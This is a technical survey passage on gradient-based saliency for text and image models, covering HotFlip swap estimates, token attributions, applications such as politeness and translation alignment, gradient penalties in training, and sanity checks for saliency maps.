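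Many models, including the one Lopardo and colleagues analyse, also add a position vector to each word's embedding. Suppose that word A's vector (2, 1) is the sum of a token embedding (1, 1) and a position vector (1, 0). The derivative with respect to A's one-hot entry is then 0.3 + 0.4 = 0.7. Software that multiplies the gradient by the whole vector reports 1.0, of which 0.3 comes from the position.

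### Estimating the effect of swapping a word

The derivatives for the absent words have a use too. Swapping one word for another lowers the old word's entry from 1 to 0 and raises the new word's from 0 to 1. To first order, the score changes by

g·e_new − g·e_old = (e_new − e_old)·g

*HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017) used this estimate to attack text classifiers, with the loss in place of the class score. One forward and one backward pass estimate the effect of every swap at every position. Computing the exact effects would take a separate forward pass for each swap, or 13,800 passes for a text of 200 characters and an alphabet of 70. In one example, changing the last letter of "mood" to a capital P changed a classifier's label for a news item from "World" (57% confidence) to "Science/Technology" (95%). *OutFlip* (2021) gives the same estimate for whole words, and *Post-hoc Interpretability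 for Neural NLP* (2021) cites HotFlip as an example of how closely explanations and adversarial examples are related.

The formula predicts that replacing word A with word B would change the score by (−1.9, −1.5)·(0.3, 0.4) = −1.17. Replacing A with a near-synonym whose embedding is (1.8, 1.1) would change it by only −0.02. The effect of a swap depends heavily on the replacement, so a single score per word can't express it.

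This also limits what we can learn from the L2 norm. The estimated change is at most the norm of the gradient times the distance between the two embeddings. It reaches that limit only if the new embedding lies along the gradient from the old one, or in the opposite direction, and the vocabulary may contain no such word. Word B has the larger gradient norm, but replacing it with a word whose embedding differs by (0.5, −0.5) has an estimated effect of zero.

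### When the estimate fails

The linear approximation holds for small changes, but two words can have embeddings that are far apart. With the saturated function from the previous section, f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), a word with the one-dimensional embedding 2 has a gradient of 0, so the estimated effect of every swap is 0. Yet swapping in a word with the embedding −1 would lower the output from 1 to −1. Ding and colleagues try to reduce errors from saturation and strong non-linearity with SmoothGrad, adding the noise to the embeddings instead of the one-hot vectors. However, the noise doesn't necessarily reach another word's embedding.

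Estimates for several swaps can't simply be added up, because one change can alter the effect of the next. For instance, removing "not" from "not good" changes how "good" affects the sentiment. Ebrahimi and colleagues recompute the gradient after each swap when they search for an attack. To save time when generating examples for adversarial training, they apply all the best swaps from a single backward pass.

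The attacks could change up to 10% of the characters, and they fooled the news classifier in more than 90% of cases, even when success required a confidence of at least 0.9 in the wrong answer. This is good evidence that the estimate can find damaging swaps. It doesn't show that the estimated sizes are accurate, because a search can succeed even if only some of its best candidates work.

Swapping words can also change a sentence's meaning, and a sentiment classifier should change its answer when "good" becomes "bad". Ebrahimi and colleagues therefore allowed a swap only if both words were the same part of speech and their embeddings had a cosine similarity above 0.8 (1 means that two vectors point in the same direction). They also excluded very common function words and other forms of the same word. Under these rules they found only 41 successful attacks with one or two swaps, 2% of the sentences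 that the classifier had labelled correctly. The rules don't guarantee an accurate estimate of a swap's effect, because cosine similarity ignores length. For example, (2, 1) and (20, 10) have a similarity of 1 but lie far apart. Making the swap and running the model again is the reliable way to check its effect.

### From tokens to highlighted text

Tokens often aren't whole words. In an example that Sun and colleagues reproduce, the model splits the surname of the actor Van Damme into "dam" and "me". Adding the dot products of the pieces gives a score for the whole name, which estimates the effect of setting all the pieces to zero. Adding norms favours words with many pieces, while averaging them can hide one very sensitive piece. The swap estimate also becomes awkward, because a replacement with a different number of pieces shifts every later token. Ebrahimi and colleagues treat inserting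 a character as a series of swaps that move each later character in the word one place along.

A word that occurs twice needs a separate score for each occurrence. Ding and colleagues warn that both occurrences use the same entry in the embedding table, so differentiating with respect to the table adds their gradients together. To keep the gradients separate, software has to make a copy of the embedding for each occurrence.

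Models also add tokens that the reader never sees. Many classifiers put a marker at the start of the text and base the prediction on the model's output at that position. Others pad short texts to a fixed length with extra tokens. These added tokens have embeddings and can receive large scores. Leaving them out of the display makes it easier to read but hides their share of the total. If the software rescales the scores before removing these tokens, one large score on a marker can make every real word look faint.

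Rescaling can mislead in other ways. Atanasova and colleagues scale the scores to between 0 and 1 for display, which hides their overall magnitude, as it does in maps of images. When scores are signed, mapping the lowest to 0 and the highest to 1 can also misrepresent individual words. For example, it turns scores of 1.0, 0 and −0.24 into 1, 0.19 and 0, so the word with no effect appears slightly important and the word that counts against the class appears irrelevant. Ding and colleagues set negative scores to zero and divide the rest by their sum. This suits their purpose of finding which source word a translated word came from, but it makes opposing words look the same as irrelevant ones.

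A colour scale can show the sign of each score by using one colour for positive scores, another for negative scores and a neutral shade for zero. The choice of colours varies between papers. Red marks positive scores in the example from Sun and colleagues but negative scores in those from Lopardo and colleagues and from Bastings and colleagues. To interpret the sign, readers also need to know which output the software differentiated. If it was the model's score for the class "negative", a positive score for "hate" means that the word supports that class. Differentiating the loss for that class instead would reverse the sign.

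## What have gradients revealed about text models?

Li and colleagues first applied their maps to models of sentiment. They trained three recurrent networks on the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, which has 11,855 sentences and sentiment labels for 215,154 phrases within them. A recurrent network reads a text one word at a time and updates a vector of numbers, called the state, after each word. The simplest of the three combines the old state with the new word and applies the tanh function, which keeps every value between −1 and 1. The second, an LSTM (long short-term memory), adds gates that control how much of the old state to keep. The third, a bidirectional LSTM, reads the text in both directions.

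| Network | Accuracy with five classes | Accuracy with two classes |
|---|---|---|
| Simple recurrent | 42.9% | 85.0% |
| LSTM | 46.9% | 87.0% |
| Bidirectional LSTM | 48.8% | 87.8% |

### Three sentences about a film

For "I hate the movie", all three networks were most sensitive to "hate". The bidirectional LSTM was sensitive to almost nothing else. In "I hate the movie that I saw last night", "hate" still stood out, but the simple network was also quite sensitive to words unrelated to sentiment.

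Li and colleagues attribute the success of LSTMs to this sharper focus on key words, but a few sentences are weak evidence for that. They also found that sentiment words stand out when one measures how far each word's embedding lies from the sentence's average embedding. That measure uses neither the gradient nor the network's output, so a map that highlights "hate" need not explain the output.

The third sentence was "I hate the movie though the plot is interesting". The simple network's map highlighted only "the plot is interesting" and gave "I hate the movie" almost no saliency, yet the network correctly classified the sentence as very negative. When Li and colleagues ran the network on "though the plot is interesting" alone, it confidently predicted a positive sentiment, so the negative prediction must have depended on "I hate the movie". They concluded that first derivatives only roughly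 approximate each word's contribution and may not suffice for highly non-linear models.

Li and colleagues considered whether the gradient had vanished, shrinking on its way back through the many steps to the first clause. They doubted this because the correct prediction showed that the network had used that clause. But saturation can also make the derivative tiny for a word the network uses, here by pushing the state to values where tanh is nearly flat. They didn't test whether saturation caused the blank clause.

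The LSTM's map emphasised the first clause, and the bidirectional LSTM's map emphasised both "hate the movie" and "plot is interesting". Without the separate test of the second clause, a reader comparing the three maps could easily have concluded that the simple network ignored "hate".

### Copying a sentence

Li and colleagues also used 4 million English sentences to train an autoencoder, a network that compresses a sentence into a vector and then reproduces the sentence word by word. At each step, they computed how sensitive the next word was to the words of the original sentence and to the words the network had already produced.

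When the network was about to produce "hate", it was most sensitive to the part of the original sentence around "hate". It had learned to match output words to input words without labelled matches. Later in the sentence, its sensitivity shifted to the words it had already produced. When it was about to produce "boring", for example, it was more sensitive to its own "plot" and "is" than to "boring" in the original.

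Li and colleagues interpret this shift as the growing influence of general language patterns. But "the plot is" could just as well continue with "interesting", so a network that reliably reproduces "boring" must get that word from the original sentence, even if its sensitivity to that sentence is low.

### How common the method became

*A Survey of the State of Explainable AI for Natural Language Processing* (Danilevsky, Qian and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 50 papers published over seven years at the field's main conferences. Of these, 29 explained predictions by the importance of features, such as words. The survey names first-derivative saliency as one of two widely used ways to compute this importance. The other is attention, the weights by which many networks combine information from different words.

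The survey places 22 of the 29 papers in a group that includes attention, gradients and other techniques, but doesn't count how many used gradients. All 29 displayed their results as saliency maps or highlighted text, so the format alone didn't show how the scores had been computed. Danilevsky and colleagues also found that the field had no formal definitions of explainability and no agreed ways to evaluate it. The applications below differ greatly in how well the researchers checked their findings.

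### Politeness

Aubakirova and Bansal (2016), in *Interpreting Neural Networks to Improve Politeness Comprehension*, trained a convolutional network to classify requests from Wikipedia and Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, as polite or impolite. The network classified 85.8% of the Wikipedia requests correctly, compared with 82.6% for an earlier classifier whose features researchers had designed from theories of politeness.

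To find out what the network had learned, Aubakirova and Bansal looked at the requests that most activated each unit. Some units responded to indefinite pronouns such as "somebody" and punctuation such as "???", cues that the older classifier lacked. Saliency maps provided supporting examples. In one impolite request, the network was most sensitive to "why would you", but "somebody" also scored fairly high. In a polite one, "help" scored much higher than "please" or "could you". The maps showed only magnitudes, not whether a word made a request more or less polite.

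Aubakirova and Bansal then added the two cues to the older classifier and removed its existing pronoun features, which had looked unimportant in the maps and in the units' activations. The classifier's accuracy rose from 82.6% to 83.8% on Wikipedia and from 65.2% to 65.7% on Stack Exchange. That is about five more correct predictions on the 436 Wikipedia test requests and three more on the 657 from Stack Exchange, and roughly half of the gains came from removing the old features. At best, these results show that the cues help to predict politeness, not that the network used them. One could test whether it did by deleting "somebody" from requests and running the network again.

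### Speech in Alzheimer's disease

In *Detecting Linguistic Characteristics of Alzheimer's Dementia by Interpreting Neural Models*, Karlekar, Niu and Bansal (2018) split transcripts of interviews with 208 patients and 104 people without dementia into 14,362 utterances, then trained networks to predict whether the speaker had Alzheimer's disease. Always answering "Alzheimer's" would be right 79.8% of the time because most utterances came from patients. Their best network reached 84.9% accuracy from the words alone and 91.1% when it also received each word's part of speech.

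Karlekar and colleagues published saliency maps for three utterances. In a correctly classified utterance from a patient, the network was sensitive to "uh", "um" and an initial "and". In one from the control group, it was sensitive to "the", "that" and "is" but not to "uh". They concluded from this that most people in the control group use fewer filler words. A map of one utterance can't show that, but counting the filler words in the transcripts could.

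In the third utterance, the network failed to identify the speaker as an Alzheimer's patient even though the filler words had high saliency. Karlekar and colleagues suggest that the utterance's length and many determiners, such as "the", outweighed the filler words. Signed scores could have shown whether the filler words moved the prediction towards Alzheimer's and the determiners moved it away.

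Karlekar and colleagues checked their findings against earlier studies of patients' speech and against groups of utterances that activated similar units. These groups also contained many short answers and utterances beginning with words like "oh" and "well". This agreement makes the findings plausible, but nobody removed the filler words to see whether the predictions changed.

### Matching words in translation

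Saliency in translation networks can be checked against an independent standard, because people can mark which word of a sentence corresponds to which word of its translation. Ding and colleagues made translation networks produce existing human translations. For each translated word, they computed a saliency score for every source word and chose the highest-scoring one as its match. They then compared these matches with the ones people had marked.

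Attention weights are the usual way to read such matches from a network. The network computes them before it outputs the next word, so they are the same whichever word it outputs, whereas a gradient can be computed separately for each possible word.

The table gives the error rate for 508 pairs of German and English sentences, after combining the matches from both directions of translation. The absolute gradient is the mean absolute value used by Li and colleagues, and the signed gradient is the dot product of the gradient and the word's embedding.

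| Scores | Convolutional | LSTM | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 37.5% | 36.9% | 42.3% |
| Absolute gradient | 35.3% | 33.5% | 43.7% |
| Absolute gradient with SmoothGrad | 39.3% | 31.5% | 30.3% |
| Signed gradient | 26.8% | 38.6% | 77.4% |
| Signed gradient with SmoothGrad | 22.3% | 23.7% | 29.0% |

The last column is for the Transformer, the architecture behind most current language models. Averaging the plain signed gradient over 30 noisy copies of the input reduced its error from 77.4% to 29.0%. The network was the same in both cases, so the plain gradient's high error came from the explanation method. Ding and colleagues conclude that the Transformer is so non-linear that the slope at a single point is almost always a poor guide to its wider behaviour. They chose the noise level using 30 of the test sentences, which may make the Transformer's smoothed result look slightly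 too good. Smoothing the attention weights in the same way didn't help, so the noise alone doesn't explain the improvement.

Keeping the sign clearly helped in the other two networks once the gradients were smoothed. In one German sentence, the absolute gradient strongly linked "nur" ("only") to the English word "should", although the human translation omitted "nur". The signed score was strongly negative, meaning that "nur" counted against "should".

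With smoothed signed gradients, the convolutional network did better than fast-align, a program built for matching words, which had an error of 27.0%. This is strong evidence that the network had learned the matches and that gradients can recover them, because a method unrelated to the network's behaviour would be unlikely to find so many correct ones. The result is less useful for measuring how faithful the gradients are. Ding and colleagues advise against using word matching as a benchmark for saliency methods, because an error can come from the network, the method or ambiguity in the matches.

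### Training a model to have the right gradients

If gradients reveal that a model relies on the wrong inputs, changing the gradients during training might correct it. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, added a penalty for sensitivity to inputs that a person has marked as irrelevant. Leaving out a standard penalty on the weights, the loss for one example with the correct class y is

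L = −log p_y + λ Σ_d A_d (∂/∂x_d Σ_k log p_k)²

A_d is 1 if input d should be irrelevant and 0 otherwise. The sum over k runs over all classes, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Ross and colleagues didn't require large gradients at relevant inputs, because a relevant input can legitimately have a small gradient when the model is far from changing its prediction.

One test of the method used images of handwritten digits with a small grey square in one corner. In the training images, the shade of the square corresponded to the digit. In the test images, it was random. An ordinary network reached 99.6% accuracy in training but only 55% on the test images, compared with 96% for the same kind of network on digits without squares. Gradient maps showed that the network relied on the square. Penalising the gradients at the square restored test accuracy to about that of the network trained without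 squares.

This check doesn't depend on whether people find the maps convincing, because the test measures how the network behaves when the misleading clue no longer works. The result wasn't guaranteed, because the training squares had only ten shades. A network could in principle have had a zero gradient at each shade and still changed its answer from one shade to the next. Evidently this network didn't learn to do that.

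Ross and colleagues also proposed a version for when nobody knows which inputs are irrelevant. It trains one network, then trains a second with a penalty on the inputs that had the largest gradients in the first, so the second has to rely on different evidence. An expert can then choose between them. For the digits, the second network already matched the accuracy of one trained without the squares.

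Their text experiment was less conclusive. They classified messages from two internet discussion groups, one about atheism and one about Christianity, with 94% accuracy. The network took one number for each of 5,000 vocabulary words, so the gradient had one value per word. The words with large gradients included "church", as expected, but also "edu", which counted towards atheism. When they trained successive networks to use different evidence, the words with large gradients changed, but accuracy on new messages was unstable.

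With embeddings, it is harder to say which inputs are irrelevant, since their dimensions have no meaning of their own. Ghaeini and colleagues also argue that people can seldom be sure that a word is completely irrelevant. They instead mark words that support the correct class and add the penalty

λ Σ_i max(0, −Z_i Σ_j ∂f/∂x_ij)

Z_i is 1 for a marked word and 0 otherwise, and j runs over the dimensions of the word's embedding. The penalty is zero whenever the sum of the word's derivatives is positive, however small that sum is. The penalty was applied at two inner layers as well as to the embeddings.

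They tested it on four datasets. In two, the task is to decide whether a sentence reports an event, and in the other two, whether it contains the word missing from another sentence. They used existing labels for event words and correct answers instead of asking people to mark words. Accuracy improved by 0.4 to 2.5 percentage points, and the proportion of marked words with a positive sum rose from about half to at least 98%.

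Ghaeini and colleagues then removed the marked words and counted how many positive examples the models still recognised. If training had made the models rely more on those words, this number should fall further. It did in the two datasets below, one for each task, but the change was much smaller than the change in the gradients.

| Dataset | Training | Marked words with a positive sum | Relative fall in recognition after removal |
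|---|---|---|---|
| ACE 2005 (events) | Ordinary | 61.6% | 32.6% |
| | With penalty | 99.3% | 40.9% |
| Children's Book Test (missing names) | Ordinary | 52.3% | 60.4% |
| | With penalty | 98.2% | 61.8% |

On the second dataset, the gradients came to agree almost perfectly with human judgement, but the model's reliance on the marked words hardly changed. So once a model has been trained on its gradients, this agreement is poor evidence of what the model relies on.

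### Synthesising text for a unit

Activation maximisation, the search for an input that strongly activates a unit, is harder for text than for images. Gradient ascent can change an embedding freely, but the result usually isn't the embedding of any word. *Interpretable Textual Neuron Representations for NLP* (Poerner, Roth and Schütze, 2018) reports an average cosine similarity of only 0.24 between embeddings optimised this way and those of the nearest real words.

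They got better results by searching over probabilities for the words at each position. The network then receives an average of all the word embeddings, weighted by these probabilities. The remaining problem is that the best input may be a blend of many words, which the network never saw in training. To avoid this, they used the Gumbel softmax:

p = softmax((log q + g)/τ)

Here q holds the current probabilities, g is random noise and τ is a temperature that they lowered gradually. Without the noise, a temperature of 1 leaves two words with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4 unchanged. A temperature of 0.1 changes them to about 0.98 and 0.02, which is nearly a single word. The noise makes the search try different words in proportion to their probabilities.

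Poerner and colleagues applied the method to a model trained on photo captions. One part predicts the next word of a caption, and the other predicts visual features of the scene. For each unit, they compared the synthesised five-word phrases with the caption phrases that activated the unit most. The numbers in brackets are activations, and the misspellings come from the model's vocabulary.

| Unit | Best phrase in the captions | Synthesised phrase |
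|---|---|---|
| Next word "umbrella" | a woman sitting under an (13.28) | campbell lawn raincoat under an (17.54) |
| Next word "race" | finish line at a horse (9.45) | horsed horseback motocycles enthusiast they (13.32) |
| A visual feature | pizza a sandwich and appetizers (48.44) | fangs calzone raspberries sandwhich pizzas (64.46) |

The synthesised phrases activated the units significantly more on average. They also revealed that the unit for "race" responded to motorcycles as well as horses, which the captions had not shown. Phrases for the visual part rarely contained words such as "a" and "and", which suggests that this part ignores them. Phrases from captions can't provide this evidence, because they contain such words whether or not the unit responds to them. These are sensible hypotheses, but Poerner and colleagues judged the methods by how strongly the phrases activated the units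 and didn't test whether the phrases help people predict what a unit will do.

Baeumel, Vijayakumar and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating the Encoding of Words in BERT's Neurons using Feature Textualization*, object that forcing the search to end in real words assumes that units represent words. They studied BERT, a language model with twelve layers, and let the search find any vector to replace a single word. For 924 units, the synthesised vectors produced an average activation of 42.5, while the most activating real word for each unit produced an average of 1.3.

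The synthesised vectors weren't close to real words either. Their average cosine similarity to the nearest word was 0.12. In BERT, "sofa" and "couch" have a similarity of 0.67, and even "sofa" and "unit" have 0.15. Baeumel and colleagues conclude that single units don't represent words and that word-based explanations of them are unfaithful.

The second conclusion goes further than the evidence. In ordinary use BERT receives only the embeddings of real tokens, so the much higher activations may never occur, and may not matter to someone studying how a unit responds to text. The search had no regulariser, and Baeumel and colleagues acknowledge that their vectors may be adversarial inputs, like the noise images that activate units in image classifiers. They also tested only single words, so a unit that responds to phrases would look meaningless.

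Baeumel and colleagues then searched for vectors that activate groups of units. For each of 100 words, they selected the units that the word activated most, relative to each unit's highest activation by any word. The word nearest to the synthesised vector was never the original word with groups of 10 units, but it was in 67% of cases with groups of 250. The search can therefore recover a word from a suitable group of units, but this is weaker evidence about how many units BERT needs to represent a word, because the word itself determined which units were in the group. Where the search failed, they suspect that the group didn't represent the word, but the search may have ended in the wrong place.

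Later work on language models returned to real tokens. In *Fluent dreaming for language models*, Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar (2024) searched for prompts that strongly activate a unit and also read fluently. They included fluency because making a prompt less natural can usually increase the activation. Favouring fluency helps keep the prompts natural, as favouring smoothness does for synthesised images. For the search, they adapted Greedy Coordinate Gradient, a method for attacking language models that uses gradients to propose token swaps, much like HotFlip, but runs the model on the candidates before choosing one.

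Prompts may not always need to be fluent to be interpretable. In *ADAPT* (2026), three raters, one of them an author, judged prompts for 60 internal features of a language model. Among prompts made by Greedy Coordinate Gradient without a fluency requirement, those with higher activations were generally easier to interpret (a correlation of 0.65), and the most activating ones were overwhelmingly interpretable. The relationship was less clear at lower activations. Restricting the search to real tokens may already exclude much of the meaningless input that an unrestricted search finds.

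## Do saliency maps depend on what the model has learned?

Nie and colleagues found that guided backpropagation can produce a recognisable picture of a cat from a network with random weights, even though such a network has learned nothing for the picture to explain. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) proposed two tests for this problem that work on any explanation method.

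### Randomising the weights and the labels

The first test replaces a trained network's weights with random ones. Adebayo and colleagues started with the top layer, which computes the class scores, and worked down until every layer was random. At every step they computed a new map and compared it with the original. They also randomised a single layer while leaving the others unchanged. If the map hardly changes, it doesn't reflect what the weights encode and can't help anyone find faults in the network.

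The second test retrains the network on the same images with shuffled labels. Large networks can memorise such labels, and the team trained theirs until they matched the shuffled labels on more than 95% of the training images. On new images these networks did no better than chance, because they had learned no relation between an image and its correct label. A useful map should therefore look different for a network trained on the correct labels. Adebayo and colleagues give the example of CT scans with randomly assigned diagnoses. If the map of a scan is the same whether the network was trained on the real or the random diagnoses, it doesn't explain how the scan relates to the diagnosis.

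They ran the weight test on Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier, randomising its weights in 17 steps. They ran both tests on smaller convolutional and fully connected networks, trained on handwritten digits (MNIST) or pictures of clothing (Fashion-MNIST).

They used four measures to compare two maps. Two were rank correlations, one of the signed scores and one of their absolute values. The third was the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares local patterns of brightness, and the fourth compared the directions of edges. As a check, they compared the gradient maps of 50 ImageNet photographs with random noise. The average similarity was within 0.002 of zero on every measure, so a clearly higher value indicates a real resemblance.

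### Which maps changed

| Method | Random weights | Shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | Map changes | Map changes substantially |
| Grad-CAM | Map changes | Map changes and becomes more fragmented |
| Guided backpropagation | Map hardly changes | Map changes but still marks most of the digit |
| Gradient times input, integrated gradients | Object stays visible, signs change | Object stays visible, signs change |

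Adebayo and colleagues conclude that plain gradients and Grad-CAM pass their tests and guided backpropagation fails. In one of their examples, an X-ray from a competition to estimate children's ages from their bones, guided backpropagation produced virtually indistinguishable maps for a trained network and one with completely random weights.

Gradient times input and integrated gradients gave mixed results. Their maps for a photograph of a junco, a small bird, still showed the bird's shape after the team had randomised several blocks of Inception v3. But the rank correlation between the original signed scores and the new ones fell to zero almost as soon as the team randomised the top layers.

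Multiplying by the input can produce both effects. Take four pixels with values 0, 0, 0.5 and 1.

| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Gradient, trained network | 2 | −1 | 1 | −2 |
| Product | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | −2 |
| Gradient, random network | −1 | 3 | −2 | 1.5 |
| Product | 0 | 0 | −1 | 1.5 |

The absolute products rank the pixels identically in both networks, so their correlation is 1. If the signs are kept, the correlation is −1, and over many random gradients it would average zero. The black pixels stay black and the bright ones tend to stay bright whatever the network has learned. Adebayo and colleagues multiplied images by random numbers instead of gradients and confirmed that the input dominates such products. The effect was strongest for mostly black images, like those in MNIST.

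Integrated gradients fails the test if the map shows only magnitudes, but Sundararajan and Taly replied in 2018 that it passes when the signs are kept. A map of magnitudes omits the signs, which are the part that depends most clearly on training.

### The comparison with an edge detector

An edge detector marks sharp changes of brightness in an image without using a network or training data. Adebayo and colleagues compared its output with saliency maps of the same photographs and found some of them strikingly similar. The maps that looked most like edges came from guided backpropagation and its variants, the methods that randomisation also affected least. An object's outline consists of edges, so an edge detector often marks the parts that a viewer expects the classifier to use.

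A network's architecture can produce edges in a saliency map without training. Adebayo and colleagues show this with a network that slides one small filter across an image, applies a ReLU at each position and adds up the results. A pixel's derivative is then the sum of the filter weights that connect it to active units. The derivatives are equal across a uniform area, because the units around every pixel follow the same pattern of activity, but they can change at an edge, where that pattern changes.

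Suppose a row of pixels has the values 1, 1, 1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, and the filter computes twice the right-hand pixel minus the left-hand one. Every unit is active except the one that spans the edge, which receives 2·0.1 − 1 = −0.8. Away from the edge and the ends of the row, each pixel's derivative is 2 − 1 = 1. The last bright pixel has a derivative of 2 and the first dark one has −1, so the edge shows up even though the filter is untrained. This example uses the plain gradient, which passes both tests, so a method can pass them and still produce outlines that don't come from training.

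### Does the outcome depend on the task?

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that guided backpropagation may have failed Adebayo and colleagues' sanity checks because of the tasks they chose. An MNIST image contains nothing but a digit, so even a random network may respond to the digit. A trained network should respond to it too, so the two maps can look alike even if the method is sensitive to the weights. Many ImageNet photographs also show a single object in the centre.

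Yona and Greenfeld frame this objection in terms of causal inference. The task determines both what the trained network learns and which images researchers use for the comparison. To isolate the network's effect on the map, researchers must account for the task, for instance by testing several. Yona and Greenfeld therefore designed tasks for which a trained network and a random one should respond to different parts of the image.

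In the simplest task, they deleted the bottom half of some MNIST digits and trained a network to recognise which images they had altered. In the second, they added a rectangle, an empty circle or nothing to each digit. One network learned to classify the addition and another to classify the digit, both with 99% accuracy. The third task used pairs of small ImageNet pictures, one from each of two groups of classes, such as an espresso and a baboon. A network learned to classify the picture from the first group, here the espresso, with about 77% accuracy.

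Guided backpropagation passed in all three experiments. Its maps marked the shape for the network that classified shapes and the digit for the network that classified digits. For the pair of pictures, they marked only the espresso when the network had the extra training, but both pictures when the network was random or lacked that training. Plain gradients did equally well in the second and third experiments.

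The evidence consists of example maps from only two methods, without similarity scores. But the design of the tasks determines which part of the image matters, so the examples do show that guided backpropagation can depend on training. This is compatible with Nie and colleagues' finding that guided backpropagation maps hardly change with the class, because they compared classes within one network, whereas Yona and Greenfeld compared networks whose filters had learned different things. Guided backpropagation may show which patterns the filters respond to without showing which class those patterns support.

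Yona and Greenfeld still accept that a map should depend on the model, but they conclude that this requirement may be too weak to separate good methods from bad ones, since both methods meet it when the task is suitable.

### How much should a map change?

In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks for Evaluations of Deep Neural Network Explanations*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) object to ranking methods by how much their maps change when the model is randomised. They had noticed that guided backpropagation did worse than plain gradients on this test, but clearly better when they covered the highest-scoring parts of an image and measured the effect on the prediction.

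One reason they give is that noise scores well. For patches A and B from two maps, SSIM contains the product

(2μ_A μ_B + C1)/(μ_A² + μ_B² + C1) · (2σ_AB + C2)/(σ_A² + σ_B² + C2)

Here μ is a patch's mean, σ² is its variance, σ_AB is the covariance of the two patches, and C1 and C2 are constants. If one map is random noise, the covariance is about zero, so the second factor is close to zero when C2 is small. A method that returned new random noise every time would therefore get an almost perfect score. Plain gradients are noisy, which may partly explain their good result.

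Binder and colleagues also point out that randomising the top layers preserves much of the network's behaviour. If the lower layers don't respond to a pixel, the layers above can't either, so a faithful map must give that pixel a low score before and after randomisation. In one photograph, the surface of a lake was irrelevant to the trained network and stayed irrelevant when they randomised the top layers.

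Strong activations tend to keep their influence when a unit's weights are randomised. Suppose a unit receives equal numbers of strong and weak activations, the strong ones are at least ten times as large, and the new weights have a mean of zero. If the strong activations together contribute a positive amount, a theorem implies that the weak ones have at most about a 3% chance of contributing more. In a network with skip connections, which copy values past a layer, randomising one late layer left the class scores closely related to the original ones, so a faithful saliency map shouldn't have changed much either.

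These arguments explain why a good method's map might change little in the early steps of the test. They are less convincing for the last step, where the guided backpropagation maps still looked the same even though no trained layer remained. Binder and colleagues recommend using the test only to check whether randomisation affects a map at all.

Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tried to repair the test. In one version, they randomised the network from the bottom up and averaged each map over 50 noisy copies of the image before comparing. On two ImageNet classifiers, this made gradient-based methods score worse but hardly changed the score of guided backpropagation. The largest gap in SSIM between methods shrank from about 0.38 to 0.34 for one classifier and from 0.50 to 0.46 for the other, so noise explained only a small part of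 it.

Their other version doesn't compare maps directly. It sorts a map's scores into bins, computes the entropy of the resulting histogram, and measures the relative rise in entropy when all the weights become random:

(entropy after − entropy before) / entropy before

The reasoning is that a random network should produce a less informative map than a trained one. A method that always returned the same kind of noise would score about zero, rather than ranking best, as it does under SSIM.

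### Text classifiers and other models

In *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification*, Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021) repeated the tests on a BERT model they had trained to recognise sentiment. They computed integrated gradients with and without the final multiplication by the difference between input and baseline.

On images, multiplying the gradient by the input preserved the visible structure of the photograph, and SSIM was about twice as high as without the multiplication. On text, the word scores no longer resembled the original ones once the weights were random, with or without the multiplication, and the median cosine similarity was close to zero. Kokhlikyan and colleagues explain that embeddings have no visible structure comparable to an outline. Adding up the products over an embedding's dimensions also lets positive and negative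 values cancel.

They conclude that saliency is more sensitive to the weights in text models than in image models. The difference may come partly from the measures, since they used SSIM for images but cosine similarity, which depends heavily on signs, for text. When they measured images with signed rank correlation, it also fell close to zero after the first randomisation, with or without the multiplication. It is safer to conclude only that integrated gradients on text avoid the problem, seen with images, of showing the reader a copy of the input.

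How much saliency maps depend on what a model has learned can vary more between models than between methods. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors*, Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues (2023) tested guided backpropagation and integrated gradients, each with and without SmoothGrad, on three networks that find objects in photographs. They inspected 15 detections for each combination and rated how much the maps changed. All four methods got the top rating of 7 on EfficientDet-D0 and a 5 on SSD. On Faster R-CNN, both versions of guided backpropagation got only 1, and their maps showed a checkerboard pattern that also raised the SSIM.

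Guided backpropagation received the top rating because EfficientDet-D0 has no ReLUs, so the modified rule never applies and the method returns the plain gradient. The ratings are subjective and the sample is small, but this case shows that a method's rating on one network may not hold for another.

Researchers still use the tests to check maps of new models. *Interpretability in Action* (2024) reports that plain gradients and SmoothGrad passed both tests on VPT, a network that plays the video game Minecraft. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies the weight test to a new image classifier, whose maps changed greatly when all its blocks had random weights.

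### What passing establishes

A map that stays the same when it should change can't explain what the network learned, but a map that changes may not explain it either. For example, a method could use the weights to seed a random number generator and display the resulting noise. Its maps would pass both tests because they depend entirely on the weights, without explaining anything about what the network learned.

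Even when a saliency method passes these tests, its maps can leave much to interpretation, as the Minecraft examples show. In one recording, VPT opened its inventory after hitting a villager disguised as a tree, and the gradient map highlighted several slots although the inventory was empty. Perhaps the network was checking whether it had collected any wood. The tests can't confirm that, because they show only that the map would look different for a different network.

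### Changing the gradients without changing the predictions

A map can also depend on the weights in a way that has no effect on the predictions. This happens when Srinivas and Fleuret add the same function g(x) to every class score. With two classes, the probability of the first is

p_1 = exp(S_1 + g) / (exp(S_1 + g) + exp(S_2 + g)) = exp(S_1) / (exp(S_1) + exp(S_2))

The factor exp(g) cancels, but ∇g remains in the gradient of each score.

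In a two-pixel example, the dog score is 3·x1 + x2, the wolf score is x1 + x2, and g is 10·x2. The table shows the values at x1 = x2 = 1.

| | Original scores | With g added |
|---|---|---|
| Dog score | 4 | 14 |
| Wolf score | 2 | 12 |
| Probability of dog | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Gradient of the dog score | (3, 1) | (3, 11) |
| Gradient of the wolf score | (1, 1) | (1, 11) |
| Gradient of dog score minus wolf score | (2, 0) | (2, 0) |
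| Gradient of the dog probability | (0.21, 0) | (0.21, 0) |

With g added, the second pixel is by far the brightest in the map of either score, although changing it does not affect the probabilities. Adding g doesn't change the difference between the scores, so it doesn't change the probability gradient, which depends only on such differences.

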